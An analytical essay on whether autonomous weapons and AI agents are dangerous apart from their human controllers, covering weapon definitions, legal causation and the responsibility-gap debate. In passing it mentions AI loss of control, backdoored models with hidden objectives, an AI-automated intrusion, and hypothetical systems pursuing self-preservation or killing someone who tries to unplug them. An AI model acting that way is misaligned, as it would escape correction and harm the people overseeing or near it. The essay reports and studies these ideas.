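# Whether autonomous systems pose risks independently of their human controllers

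## The two claims in dispute and the terms they use

Autonomous systems are machines or programs that, once activated, choose and carry out actions without a person approving each one. Some are weapons that find and attack targets after launch. Others are AI agents, which use language models to carry out multi-step tasks on a computer. As armies, companies and private users hand more work to these systems, people have come to disagree about whether the danger lies in the systems themselves or in those who build and use them.

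People who locate the danger in the users often make two claims together. The first, about control, is that a machine has no will of its own, so whatever it does results from somebody's decision to build it, deploy it or give it an order. On this view, harm from autonomous systems depends on their human controllers, and the danger is a bad person with a capable machine. The philosopher Michael Robillard has developed a version of this argument for weapons. The second claim, about hostility, is that a system that optimises a goal, meaning that it searches for the actions that score best on some measure, threatens nobody because it hates nobody and craves no power. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Stuart Russell have argued in public over whether a system without such motives can still be a threat.

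A case can count against one claim without counting against the other. A land mine is dangerous without being hostile, which counts against the claim about hostility. It doesn't count against the claim about control, since the soldiers who laid the mine are clearly responsible for it. A software bug that shuts down a hospital differs from the mine because a programmer caused the harm but nobody wanted it.

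People move easily from one claim to the other because they usually assume, without saying so, that serious harm requires someone or something that intends it. On that assumption, if the machine cannot intend harm, a person must. People who make the opposing claim reject this assumption. In their view, harm can arise with no malicious person involved, because the system met a situation its designers had not foreseen, or because it did exactly what its instructions rewarded and the instructions were poor. They need not think that machines are hostile or deny that people built them.

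The strong form of the opposing claim is that autonomy and badly chosen goals make the risk without malice (the probability of harm given that no controller intends it) large enough to deserve separate attention. The weak form, that machines have accidents, is trivial because everyone accepts it.

### Autonomous weapons and remotely piloted drones

The most familiar definition of an autonomous weapon comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's policy directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). It covers any weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", as quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The definition expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, so a weapon's autonomy depends on whether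 it needs a person's input before it attacks, not on whether a person can stop it.

The 2023 version of the policy replaced the 2012 version's "human operator" with "operator". The change matters less than it might seem, because the new text defines an operator as a person, as Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) points out. The US Congressional Research Service observes that the definitions depend on the operator's role in choosing targets and deciding to attack, and hardly at all on the weapon's sophistication.

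The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that watches over the law of war, defines autonomous weapons in nearly the same way, as weapons that select and apply force to targets without human intervention. In its account, a person activates the weapon, which then strikes whenever its sensor readings match a stored description of a target. That person may therefore not know which target the weapon will strike, or when and where, as the Turkish news outlet Anews explained in November 2026. Governments long had no common definition, but in September 2026 a United Nations group of governmental experts settled on a similar characterisation, based on a system's ability to identify, select and engage a target without intervention by its human operator.

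A remotely piloted drone, by contrast, is an uncrewed vehicle whose targeting decisions a person makes at a distance. Most military drones still fall into this category, including many with a good deal of automation. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Operation Spiderweb, the Ukrainian strike on Russian airfields in June 2025. Software on the quadcopters could correct their flight after the radio link failed and could recognise and rank targets, but operators still picked the final target groups on their screens. The Pentagon calls a weapon "semi-autonomous" if it engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

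An autonomous weapon does not have to use artificial intelligence. The Israeli Harpy, in service since the early 1990s, detects radar emissions and dives on their source. Ship-defence guns such as the American Phalanx have engaged incoming missiles on their own since the 1970s. Some definitions are broad enough to include the land mine, although the Pentagon excludes mines from its policy on autonomous weapons. The popular picture of a drone that thinks for itself therefore wrongly includes drones that people steer and leaves out simple machines that already attack without a person approving the target.

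The boundary also depends on people's choices. Anduril, an American defence company, builds a drone called the Altius that can reportedly carry out an entire mission alone, yet the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still make the final call on each target. Just Security concludes that a weapon is autonomous partly because someone has chosen to let it act, which supports those who stress human control. But what that permission covers can widen without anyone deciding to widen it. Suppose a commander sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation, and the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. The American definitions leave open whether the drones may now hunt the tanks one by one, and whether the commander has still "selected" those targets. The definitions may soon change, because a 2026 White House memorandum ordered the Pentagon to review and update the policy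 within 90 days.

The U.S. Department of Defense policy, which contains the best-known rules on autonomous weapons, does not cover autonomous "cyberspace capabilities" or unarmed platforms. An AI agent that breaks into a computer network may be as autonomous as any missile and still fall outside the policy, so assessing whether autonomy is dangerous requires looking at more than weapons.

### Objectives and controllers

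An objective is the quantity or instruction that designers build or train a system to satisfy. In a Harpy, it amounts to a rule to attack emitters of a certain kind. In a modern AI system, the objective shapes behaviour less directly, through training. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, describes a neural network as many simple units joined by connections of varying strength. When the network makes mistakes during training, an algorithm adjusts those strengths so that the network's outputs fit the training objective better. The designers choose the objective and the data, but nobody writes the resulting behaviour line by line. An agent in use also receives an instruction from its user, which adds a further objective to those from training.

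"Human controllers" also loosely covers at least three groups of people. Designers decide what the system can do and what its goals are. Deployers decide to use it in a given place and under given limits. Operators run it at the time. The U.S. Department of Defense divides duties along roughly these lines. The armed services must design and test weapons to minimise the probability and consequences of failure. Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, though supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against incoming attack need no such review. Commanders in the field must use each weapon in ways consistent with its design, testing and approval. Operators must be trained in what the system can and cannot do. These requirements are meant to ensure "appropriate levels of human judgment", a standard whose meaning remains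 unsettled.

The designer, the deployer and the operator can have different degrees of control in a single case. A 2021 United Nations report described the use in Libya of the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone. According to the report, forces used the drone against convoys and retreating fighters with no data link between operator and munition, which led some analysts to call it fully autonomous. Its maker, STM, disputes this and says that a human operator carries out every precision strike. If the analysts are right, the designer planned for an operator to control each strike, but the deployer chose to use the drone in a way that left it with effectively no operator at the moment of attack. The statement "It depends on its human controllers" would then be true of the deployer but misleading about the operator.

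Human Rights Watch notes that the glossary of the Pentagon's policy lists possible causes of failure in autonomous weapons, including human error, poor interaction between people and machines, malfunctions and faulty software. All of these can happen even when people are doing their best.

### Misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks

For general-purpose AI (systems that can do many kinds of task) Bengio and colleagues sort risks into three categories. Malicious use, or misuse, means that someone sets out to do harm with the system: fraud, manipulation, cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions are failures of the system itself, and the category is wider than the word suggests. It runs from ordinary unreliability, such as fabricated information or flawed code, to loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it.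 Agents make the ordinary failures worse, because they act on their own and people have less chance to step in before the damage is done. Systemic risks come from the widespread deployment of capable AI across society and the economy. The examples include lost jobs and a weakening of people's ability to make their own informed choices. (The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, for the risk of large-scale harm from general-purpose models.)

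Only one of these categories requires malice by definition. A malfunction can cause harm that no one intended, and a systemic harm may result from the actions of millions of users, each with a harmless purpose. The classification therefore conflicts with the view that only bad people make such systems dangerous, but it does not refute that view, because it does not show how much harm falls in each category.

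Bengio and colleagues also caution that the categories are not "exhaustive or mutually exclusive", and their own material shows how they overlap. In November 2025 an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80 to 90 per cent of the effort in a computer intrusion, with people involved only at critical decision points. This was misuse, but an autonomous system did most of the work. The categories also overlap if someone tampers with a model during development and plants a hidden objective in it. The company that later deployed the model would see what looked like a malfunction, although the model was behaving as the saboteur intended. Researchers have trained models to pursue simple hidden objectives, but whether such tampering is feasible in practice remains unproven. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Bengio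 and colleagues discuss it as a threat to human autonomy, a systemic risk, but it may also lead an operator to let a malfunction through. Often an incident cannot be attributed to the machine or the people alone, and any tally of incidents by cause depends on how its compilers treat the mixed ones.

### Where the arguments part ways

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) studies how people argue about AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, where researchers, executives and writers talk for two or three hours at a time. It covers episodes 1 to 493, from April 2018 to March 2026, except two that were unavailable. Language models first summarised what each guest said about the risks and effects of AI. DeepSeek and Claude then separately broke each summary into conclusions and the premises behind them, and GPT-4.1 compared the two versions and settled on a final one. The models labelled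 each premise as a definition, a fact, a forecast, a causal claim or a value judgement, and added premises that the speaker seemed to take for granted.

This produced 1,943 conclusions about AI risk, of which 209 concerned existential risk, the possibility that AI destroys humanity. The models classed 87 of these as optimistic, 106 as pessimistic and 16 as neutral. They also grouped the arguments by the causal story that each relied on, and both of the reassuring claims turned up:

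- *Misuse, not machine agency.* AI systems are tools with no will of their own, their harms come from human decisions that they enable or amplify, and so the danger to civilisation starts with people. Eight speakers argued this way, in eight chains of reasoning.
- *Designed, not evolved.* The urge to dominate comes from natural selection. People design AI, so it lacks such drives and has no motive to threaten anyone. Five speakers, six chains.

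The most common argument on the pessimistic side was about misaligned goals. In this argument, a very capable system pursues aims that do not match human welfare, adopts sub-goals such as self-preservation and gathering resources, and pushes humanity aside. Twelve speakers made this argument, in 14 chains. Only four described AI turning hostile and attacking its makers, so reassurance about hostility mostly answers a claim that few of these pessimists made. It has more force against the part of their argument about self-preservation, which the optimists trace to evolution and the pessimists to the pursuit of almost any goal.

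Pessimists also worried about human misuse. Seven speakers feared that concentrated AI power would lead to authoritarian control, and three feared that AI would help people who want to cause as much harm as possible. Koçak and colleagues describe misuse as partly a shared concern. The two sides disagree about whether it replaces the risk from autonomous systems or adds to it. That seems right, and it is a more useful question than which of the two is "the real risk", because evidence that misuse is a serious risk does not show that accidents are not.

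To find where the arguments conflict, the researchers had the models compare 9,182 pairs of chains, each with one optimistic and one pessimistic chain. The conclusions contradicted each other in 7,526 pairs. The models then looked for root disagreements, which are those that don't depend on another disagreement in the same pair. On average, 40.1 per cent of the roots were causal claims and 25.7 per cent were forecasts. Values accounted for 11.1 per cent and facts for 19.0 per cent, although facts made up 38.6 per cent of the premises. Both sides think extinction would be terrible and mostly agree about the present, but they disagree about what causes what and what will happen. An earlier project, in which opposing experts argued with one another for months, reached a similar result.

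Definitions made up only about 4 per cent of the roots, but that figure is uncertain. Speakers left nearly 40 per cent of their definitional premises unstated, so the models had to infer them. Two people who use "control" in different senses can also look as if they disagree about causes.

One podcast can supply a good catalogue of the arguments in circulation and show which premises conflict. It cannot show how common a view is among experts, since Fridman chose the guests and the groups are small, with eight speakers in one and twelve in another. Nor can it show who is right, which Koçak and colleagues do not try to judge. Their checks on the models are encouraging but narrow. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted chains without reservation, but they worked from the models' summaries of 30 speakers, not the recordings.

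The counts also concern extinction, which is a much higher threshold than serious harm. Sergey Levine, a robotics researcher, told Fridman that current risks have more to do with human misuse, and with systems not optimised well enough for safety and reliability, than with systems that are too capable. The models classified this as optimistic about extinction and pessimistic about the safety of AI systems, so these figures count Levine as an optimist even though he grants that an unreliable machine can do harm without anyone misusing it.

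## What "independently of human controllers" can mean

When people say that a machine can be dangerous independently of its controllers, they may mean any of four things:

- *Nobody wished for the harm.* No designer, deployer or operator wanted to hurt these people.
- *Nobody had control at the time.* No person could steer or stop the machine before it did the damage.
- *The designers did not intend it.* The machine behaved in a way that its makers had not meant it to.
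- *No human decision lay behind it.* The harm would have happened whatever people had decided.

A harm can be independent of a person's control without being independent of their intentions, and vice versa. Someone who launches an autonomous drone at a crowd and then smashes the radio has no control over it when it strikes, but they intended the deaths. A driver may be steering a car when it hits a child without intending any harm.

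Whoever fires a weapon usually intends to harm somebody, so for weapons the question is whether they intended the particular harm. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons uses the term "unintended engagement" for damage to people or objects that the operators did not mean to target, including civilian damage beyond what the law of war and the commander's intent allow. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, a safety study for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, also ties control to what operators intend. He writes that operators have effective control if they can predict what a system will do in the place where they use it and can correct it when it goes wrong, and that they lose control when it stops behaving as they intended. By that definition, the drone launched at the crowd has not gone out of control, although nobody can call it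 back.

### Why "a human built it" settles so little

People make all artefacts, so no artefact can do harm independently of every human decision. This is true even if one AI system writes another, because a person started the first. But because this applies to every machine, it doesn't help distinguish dangerous machines from safe ones. It also leaves open whether anyone wanted the harm, could have stopped it or had designed the machine to behave that way.

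Lawyers know the problem from the "but-for" test, the usual first test of causation in Anglo-American law. An act passes if the harm would not have happened without it, so far too many things pass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* gives the example of the Spanish Armada's defeat. Oxygen in the air over England, timber in Scotland and Henry VIII's obesity were all probably necessary for it, but few people would call each of them a cause.

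The decision to build a machine is usually more than a remote cause of the harm it does, and it matters for prevention because people could have avoided the harm by not building the machine. But to conclude that the danger lies in the builder, we also need to know what the builder could have foreseen, what they could have changed, and what other people did afterwards.

### Five cases

The other three descriptions do distinguish between cases, most of which don't involve AI.

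| Case | Nobody wished for this harm | Nobody had control at the time | Designers did not intend it | No human decision behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land mine kills a farmer after the war | Usually true | True | False: it works as built | False |
| Machine gun keeps firing after the gunner releases the trigger | True | Partly true | True | False |
| Trained guard dog bites a visitor | True, unless the handler ordered it | Depends on the lead | True of the trainer | False |
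| Virus escapes from a laboratory | True | True | True | False |
| Remotely piloted drone kills civilians on orders | False | False | False: it hits what the operator picks | False |

Soldiers cannot aim a land mine at a particular person, and it can kill civilians decades after they laid it against an enemy, according to ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), a yearly survey by an international campaign against mines and cluster munitions. The mine still works after the war, when the soldiers no longer want to stop an enemy column. Mines and unexploded ordnance killed or wounded 6,929 people in 2025, 84 per cent of them civilians, according to the next year's survey, as reported in the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). In Syria, the toll rose by more than half, to 1,602, as civilians went home after the fall of the Assad government.

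Some of those who lay mines may well mean to hurt civilians, so we can't assume that all of those civilian casualties were unintended. Myanmar, where both the army and its opponents still lay mines, had the most casualties, at 1,891. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) lists new use among the reasons for the global toll. Humanity & Inclusion's *Civilian Casualties Remain Alarmingly High as Use of Landmines Spreads* attributes "a large part" of the previous year's recorded victims to explosives that outlasted the fighting, but doesn't give a percentage.

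Unlike the mine, the machine gun that won't stop firing, which soldiers call a runaway gun, is broken. A bent or worn part no longer catches the mechanism when the gunner releases the trigger. The U.S. Marine Corps' *M240B Medium Machine Gun*, a handout for trainee officers, gives a firing rate of 650 rounds a minute and a standard belt of 100 rounds, so a runaway gun would empty a full belt in about nine seconds. The gunner still has some control, and can keep the gun pointed somewhere safe and twist the belt until it jams.

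*Humanity's Final Arms Race*, a Common Dreams essay on autonomous weapons, borrows Scharre's example of the runaway gun, which keeps firing because a part has failed. The essay says that autonomous weapons by definition lack a gunner who can step in. That goes too far, since the usual definitions include weapons that a person supervises and can override. The essay is more convincing when it says that software need not be defective to keep repeating a dangerous mistake. Its examples include a neural network for Pittsburgh hospitals that classed asthma as lowering the risk from pneumonia.

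The dog is the only one of the five that may be angry with its victim. Even so, the visitor's safety depends on the training, the lead and the gate. If the handler orders the attack, the same bite becomes a deliberate assault, although nothing about the dog has changed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, animal behaviour can be the relevant cause of a harm in law, but only people and organisations such as companies and states can be legally responsible. So the dog can be the cause of the injury while the owner is legally responsible for it.

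The escaped virus is the closest example of what worries people about autonomous systems. It has no motive, and nobody can recall it because it spreads by copying itself. But people decided to keep it in the building and chose the seals on the doors, and those decisions may have mattered more than anything anyone could do after it escaped. Human choices can therefore determine the outcome at one stage even if they have almost no effect at the next.

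With the obedient drone, the danger lies in the people who give and carry out the order. Making the drone more reliable would increase that danger, because it would serve a criminal better. By contrast, making a machine gun less likely to keep firing after the trigger is released protects everyone near it. Measures against accidents and measures against crime can therefore conflict, which is a practical reason to distinguish the two risks.

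### How several causes can each be real

Courts accept that a harm can have several causes, although people often argue as if one cause ruled out the others. The soldier and the mine can both have caused the farmer's death. Ordinarily, each cause is necessary for the harm, and only all of them together are sufficient. A factory made the mine, a soldier laid it, nobody cleared it, and the fuse still worked. If any one of these had been different, the farmer would have lived. The law commonly holds a wrongdoer fully liable in such cases, even though their act was only one of the causes.

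The but-for test fails when there is more than enough to cause the harm. Suppose two fires, each big enough to destroy a house, join and burn it down. If either fire had been absent, the other would still have burned the house down, so the test implies that neither was a cause, which is absurd. The philosopher J. L. Mackie and the legal scholar Richard Wright proposed similar fixes. In Wright's version, something is a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for the harm, even if another set would also have been sufficient. Each fire is a necessary part of its own set, so both are causes.

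An operator's error and a software error can each be enough to cause the same harm. Suppose a drone attacks any building that is on the operator's list or that its software recognises as a barracks. A school meets both conditions because the operator mistyped an address and the software misread the roof. Someone defending the operator could truthfully say that the software would have caused the attack anyway, and the software could be defended in the same way, but neither defence is an excuse.

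Under the doctrine of superseding causes, a later actor breaks the causal chain between an earlier act and a harm if they act voluntarily, independently and with great fault. That usually means intentionally and sometimes recklessly, but not merely negligently. If a thief steals a drone and murders someone with it, the manufacturer will normally escape liability for the death. The later actor must also be a responsible agent, which excludes very young children, the insane and, presumably, machines. If machines are excluded, an autonomous weapon's choice of target would not break the chain between the people who deployed it and the victim, which supports those who stress human control. However, courts also refuse liability when a harm comes about in a freakish way, and a judge might treat very strange machine behaviour as such a case.

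The lack of any way to stop a machine explains a harm only if a person with a stop button would have noticed the problem and pressed it soon enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar case, in which someone destroys the life preserver on a tug and a crewman later falls overboard and drowns. The missing life preserver made a difference only if somebody would have thrown it in time and near enough to him.

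### The claim in numbers

Some legal economists identify a cause with whatever raises the probability of harm. That idea suits this dispute, because malice and autonomy can both raise it. If every use of a system either has malice behind it or does not, then

P(harm) = P(malice) · P(harm | malice) + P(no malice) · P(harm | no malice)

where the upright bar means "given". The last factor, P(harm | no malice), is the risk without malice. People who think it large enough to matter are not saying that malice makes no difference. Harm would be statistically independent of malice only if P(harm | malice) equalled P(harm | no malice), so that a murderer's drone was no more dangerous than a farmer's. Hardly anyone would defend that, and refuting it does nothing to the actual claim.

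Take 10,000 deployments of some system, with invented figures. One per cent are malicious and cause harm half the time, which makes 50 cases. The other 9,900 cause harm 0.2 per cent of the time, which makes 19.8 on average. Malice makes a deployment 250 times as dangerous, yet preventing every malicious deployment would leave about 28 per cent of the harm, because innocent deployments outnumber malicious ones by 99 to 1. Changing the figures changes who is right in practice (malicious deployments cause harm half the time in every row):

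| Malicious deployments | Harm rate without malice | Harms with malice | Harms without malice | Share left if malice ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.2% | 50 | 19.8 | 28% |
| 1% | 0.002% | 50 | 0.2 | 0.4% |
| 1% | 2% | 50 | 198 | 80% |
| 10% | 0.2% | 500 | 18 | 3.5% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 5 | 20 | 80% |

A government could reasonably spend nearly all its effort on criminals if accidents are as rare as in the second row, but it would miss most of the harm by doing so if they are as common as in the third. If 1 per cent of deployments are malicious, malice and accidents cause equal harm when about one innocent deployment in 200 goes wrong.

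The last row shows why the share of harm that occurs without malice is, on its own, a poor guide to how dangerous the machines are. Malice is ten times rarer than in the first row and total harm has fallen from about 70 cases to 25, but the share without malice has risen to 80 per cent, even though the machines are exactly as safe as before. The rate of harm without malice, measured from real deployments, is a better guide.

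The table also gives every harm equal weight. If each malicious case hurt ten times as many people as each accident, accidents would account for only about 4 per cent of the victims in the first row. Accidents could also do more harm than malicious cases. Scharre warns that identical systems are likely to share the same software flaw, so many could fail at once. An average of 19.8 accidents might then mean none in most years and thousands in a bad one.

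People doing the same job also have accidents, so even a high accident rate does not prove that autonomy is to blame. Scharre compares autonomous weapons with similar weapons that wait for a person's approval. He accepts that autonomous systems may outperform people in normal conditions, but expects them to fail badly in conditions that their programming did not cover. If people would cause harm in 0.3 per cent of deployments, a machine that causes harm in 0.2 per cent of the same deployments reduces the overall risk, although it still causes some harm that nobody wanted.

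A measured rate may also cover only some of the failures that belong under "no malice". *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) advises AI companies on reporting the risks of models they use in-house. It includes "autonomous AI misbehavior", in which a model takes harmful actions on its own initiative, but leaves out plain incompetence, such as faulty code for a task beyond the model's abilities. Both count as harm without malice if no controller wanted the result.

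### Malice, recklessness, negligence and blameless error

Harm without malice can still be someone's fault. Suppose the virus escapes through a faulty door seal. If a technician damaged the seal because he wanted an epidemic, he acted with malice. If he knew the seal was leaking but carried on to finish the experiment, he was reckless. If he skipped a check that any careful technician would make, he was negligent. If he followed a sound procedure exactly and the seal had a flaw that no inspection could have found, he was not at fault. The epidemic is the same in all four cases, but only the first case belongs in the first half of the equation. The other three are harm without malice.

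Much of the harm in the second half may therefore come from human failings. For example, gunners can cause a runaway gun by habitually half-pulling the trigger, which wears down the parts that should stop the gun. Someone who says "the problem is people" may mean that people are careless, which may often be true. That is different from claiming that a machine is dangerous only in the hands of someone who wants to do harm, and it calls for different remedies. The threat of prison may deter a saboteur and perhaps a reckless technician, but training and inspection work better against forgotten checks. When nobody is to blame for an error, the only things left to change are the machine, the procedure and how much work people hand over to the machine.

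The line between recklessness and acceptable risk is harder to draw for a system with many users. In the first row of the table, a company that knows its accident rate can be almost certain that some of its 9,900 innocent customers will cause harm, although it wants no harm and cannot say which customers will cause it. Car makers are in much the same position, and few people accuse them of malice. *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter by Grey and Segerie (2025), describes companies that accept known risks for profit as indifferent, and treats indifference as something that makes every other kind of risk worse. Whether such a company is reckless depends on what the system is good for and how much it would have cost to make it safer.

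## The argument that the danger lies in the people

People who think that autonomous systems are dangerous only because of their controllers need not believe that there is a villain behind every harm. Their best argument goes like this:

1. Machines have no intentions of their own.
2. Whatever a machine does therefore carries out the plans of the people who designed it and the people who use it.
3. So when a machine does harm, the danger came from those people.
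4. The remedy is to change what those people do, and fear of the machine is a distraction.

Michael Robillard, a military ethicist and Iraq war veteran, applied this argument to weapons in *The ‘Killer Robots’ Are Us* (The New York Times, 2018). The year before, 116 founders of robotics and AI companies had called on the United Nations to ban killer robots. Robillard worries about these weapons too, but he thinks the campaigners confuse possible abuses of the technology with features of the technology itself, and that their language risks absolving programmers and soldiers. Because programmers write their intentions into the software, he sees a killer robot as an institution's plans in mechanical form, and the institution as people who took certain jobs, wrote certain code and put it to military use.

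### The army that runs the program by hand

Robillard asks readers to imagine an army of people who physically carry out the same decisions and procedures as a robot's software. He asks whether this army would be any less morally troubling than the robot, and whether and how we would want to ban it. If the army is as bad as the robot, the computer isn't what makes the robot bad, and the deep moral problems of autonomous weapons are the ones that war has always raised.

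This argument works against anyone who thinks that a computer makes killing worse. But suppose the procedure wrongly counts any group of men carrying long metal objects as an enemy patrol. The army follows it to the letter and kills a party of surveyors, whom nobody wanted to hurt. The fault in the procedure is just as deadly whether people or a computer carry it out. Robillard also has to assume that his soldiers never depart from the procedure, when real soldiers might notice the surveyors' tripods and hold their fire.

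Robillard says that it is hard to divide responsibility among the many people behind any collective action, and his examples include the Challenger disaster and the BP oil spill. Both were accidents, so his argument allows for a large risk even when no one intends harm.

### Two meanings of autonomy

Johnson and Verdicchio (2017), in *Reframing AI Discourse*, defend the first step. They think much of the fear of AI comes from confusing two meanings of "autonomy". In people, autonomy is the capacity to choose how to act, which is why we expect them to follow rules. In a machine, it means only that the course of action depends on conditions the program meets while it runs, without a person stepping in. Their example is a program that buys shares in the best company on the market. If two companies tie, one version asks its user to choose, and another takes the first in alphabetical order or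 picks at random. The second version is more autonomous, but it has no more will of its own than the first. LeCun's argument that machines lack the drives that evolution gave animals supports the same step.

Even if all this is true of today's machines, it doesn't show that they are safe, since a land mine has no intentions either. Johnson and Verdicchio's own account also gives a reason for concern. Someone who buys a robot to water the garden stops watching it, and so can't tell what it has encountered or what it will do next. They conclude that autonomy and unpredictability go together, and that in some cases even the designers cannot foresee the output. They find this less alarming than it sounds, because the unpredictability comes from what people don't know. But people will struggle to prevent a machine's mistakes if they can't predict what it will do, whatever the reason.

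They also criticise what they call "sociotechnical blindness", which means overlooking the people who design, launch, monitor and maintain AI. They propose calling the computer and its program an "artefact", and using "AI system" for the artefact together with the people and institutions around it. Even if a drone picks its own targets, somebody decides to launch it, and a strike counts as an act of war only because governments treat it as one.

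The proposal is a useful reminder, but it can't settle the dispute, and neither can the fact that people build every machine. We would still need to know how often the machine does something that the people in the system did not want.

In *AI Anxiety*, Johnson and Verdicchio advise readers to "follow the humans", meaning those who invest in AI, design it and decide when it has had enough testing. But they accept that people may adopt "inadequately bounded" AI, that such AI can get out of human control, and that switching it off will become more disruptive as people come to depend on it. So they grant that the danger depends partly on the decision to adopt a system and partly on how well its designers have limited it.

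### Are tools neutral?

The argument often rests on an older thesis that tools are value-neutral. On this view, a hammer is neither good nor bad in itself, and only the person who swings it can deserve praise or blame. In *AI is not an agent*, Margaryan (2025) quotes a related remark by the Russian philosopher Berdyaev, who wrote in 1933 that technology supplies only means and that the aims of life must come from elsewhere. Margaryan was answering the historian Yuval Harari, who had said that AI is an agent and not a tool. She argues that an agent acts with forethought and intention and can reflect on itself, which machines currently cannot do, so AI should stay a tool under human control.

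However, a tool need not be neutral. Margaryan herself warns that people may come to depend on AI tools and the logic built into them, and lose some of their privacy and agency as a result. Langdon Winner is the best-known critic of neutrality, and scholars often cite his 1980 essay "Do Artifacts Have Politics?" to show how a technology can establish or preserve a social order. In *Agents without Agency* (2025), Timaite and Castelle apply this criticism to AI, arguing that designers' values and ideas enter these systems and may lead to biased outcomes for some groups. They still hold companies and developers accountable for what they build, so those who stress human responsibility can accept that tools are not neutral and keep their main point.

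We can test whether a tool adds to the danger by keeping the people the same and changing the tool. Suppose some soldiers have orders to keep an enemy out of a field. If they guard it with rifles, they can hold their fire when a farmer walks across, but if they lay mines and leave, they can't stop a mine from going off under him. The soldiers' intentions are the same, but the farmer is in more danger from the mines. Robillard could correctly reply that somebody chose the mines, but that choice matters to the farmer only because mines and rifles do different things.

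### Behaviour that nobody wrote down

The second step, that a machine carries out people's plans, is hardest to defend for machines that learn. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, describes how the programmer's role has changed from "coder" to "creator of software organisms". In an ordinary program, a person writes every instruction, so every error is the programmer's, and someone can find and fix it. In an expert system, which reasons from stored facts and rules, a person can still read and correct the rules. A neural network has no list of rules to read, so people can only try inputs and see what comes out.

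Some machines keep learning by trial and error while they are in use. Matthias gives the example of a system that runs sixteen lifts in a ninety-storey tower. If a conference is held on the 34th floor for a week, the system should learn to keep idle lifts there, and to stop afterwards. It can learn this only by trying things, some of which will turn out badly. Matthias concludes that errors are unavoidable in this kind of learning, and that the designer has to permit them.

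Robillard briefly answers the point about learning. He takes the objectors to mean that complex systems have emergent properties that are more than the sum of their parts, which would make the robot an agent with rights and moral accountability. He reasonably doubts this, but the objection doesn't depend on it. Suppose his army runs a trained neural network by hand. Each soldier multiplies some numbers from a table, adds them up and passes the result along, until the last soldier reads off "attack". No soldier meant to attack this target, and no programmer chose the numbers in the table, because training produced them. If the designers wanted to destroy tanks and the numbers lead the army to attack school buses, the army defeats the designers' plan even though it follows their procedure.

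Johnson and Verdicchio's better answer is that learning has limits. Designers choose what a machine can sense and what its moving parts can do. The Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, moves unpredictably but will never climb a wall. A Microsoft chatbot learned racial slurs from Twitter users, but it didn't learn to use internet banking. Johnson and Verdicchio make the same point against the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who imagined a chess robot that kills a person who tries to unplug it. They say the robot would need a weapon, or an arm that could hold one, and software to control it, all of which somebody would have to provide.

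That is a good reason to give machines no more equipment than they need, but it is less reassuring when the job requires dangerous equipment. A drone equipped to destroy vehicles can destroy the wrong one. An AI agent that can run code and use a web browser can do much of what a person can do at a computer, possibly including internet banking. Johnson and Verdicchio also say that any command a robot carries out must have entered its memory through a programmer or through machine learning. A command that was learned may be there without anyone's knowledge. They add that more testing or closer observation might have prevented the slurs. That may well be right, but it would mean the designers were careless rather than malicious.

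### The responsibility gap

Matthias thinks learning machines also undermine the usual way of assigning responsibility. People are responsible for what they do, he says, only if they know the relevant facts and can choose freely among alternatives. The manufacturer of an ordinary product transfers control to the user through the operating manual. If you use a candle properly and still burn your house down, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. With a learning machine, neither of them may be able to predict what it will do. Matthias imagines a lift that leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so he misses a meeting and his firm loses money, and an improved version of AIBO, Sony's robot dog, that learns that galloping saves its battery and then runs into a child. He thinks it would be unjust to blame anyone for harms that nobody had enough control to prevent,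 and he calls these cases the "responsibility gap".

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, turned this into an argument against autonomous weapons. In his example, an aircraft directed by an advanced AI deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. There was no targeting error, and a human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow considers who could answer for the deaths:

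- *The programmers* may have warned the army about the system's limits. The more the system learns for itself, the less they control or can predict what it does.
- *The commanding officer* gave orders that influenced the machine but did not determine its choice.
- *The machine* cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it.

Sparrow believes that a war can be just only if somebody can be held responsible for the deaths in it. He concludes that it would be unethical to use future machines that choose their targets in some real sense, because nobody could fairly be held responsible for the deaths they cause. Blaming the officer who deployed the machines would mean punishing someone for what they could not control. By contrast, he compares existing autonomous weapons to long-range artillery, where the officer who orders the shelling accepts the risk that some shells will land off target.

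Robillard (2017), in *No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, calls the idea behind this gap incoherent because it requires a machine that makes genuine decisions but bears no responsibility for them. He argues that the weapon must be either an institution in physical form or a genuine agent. If it is an institution, we should treat its actions like those of any other group of people. If it is an agent, it is responsible for what it does and may also have rights. Sparrow's example of child soldiers is a problem for this view, because they make many decisions of their own yet are neither institutions nor fully responsible agents.

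Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots’ Killings*, accept that children can create such a gap. If two ten-year-olds commit a murder that their parents could not reasonably have foreseen, perhaps no one is fully responsible. But Simpson and Müller deny that child soldiers create one. Adults who arm children know what is likely to happen, and it is negligent to give anyone a dangerous tool they are not competent to use. In the same way, senior officers and politicians would be responsible for unjust killings by nearly autonomous robots they sent into battle.

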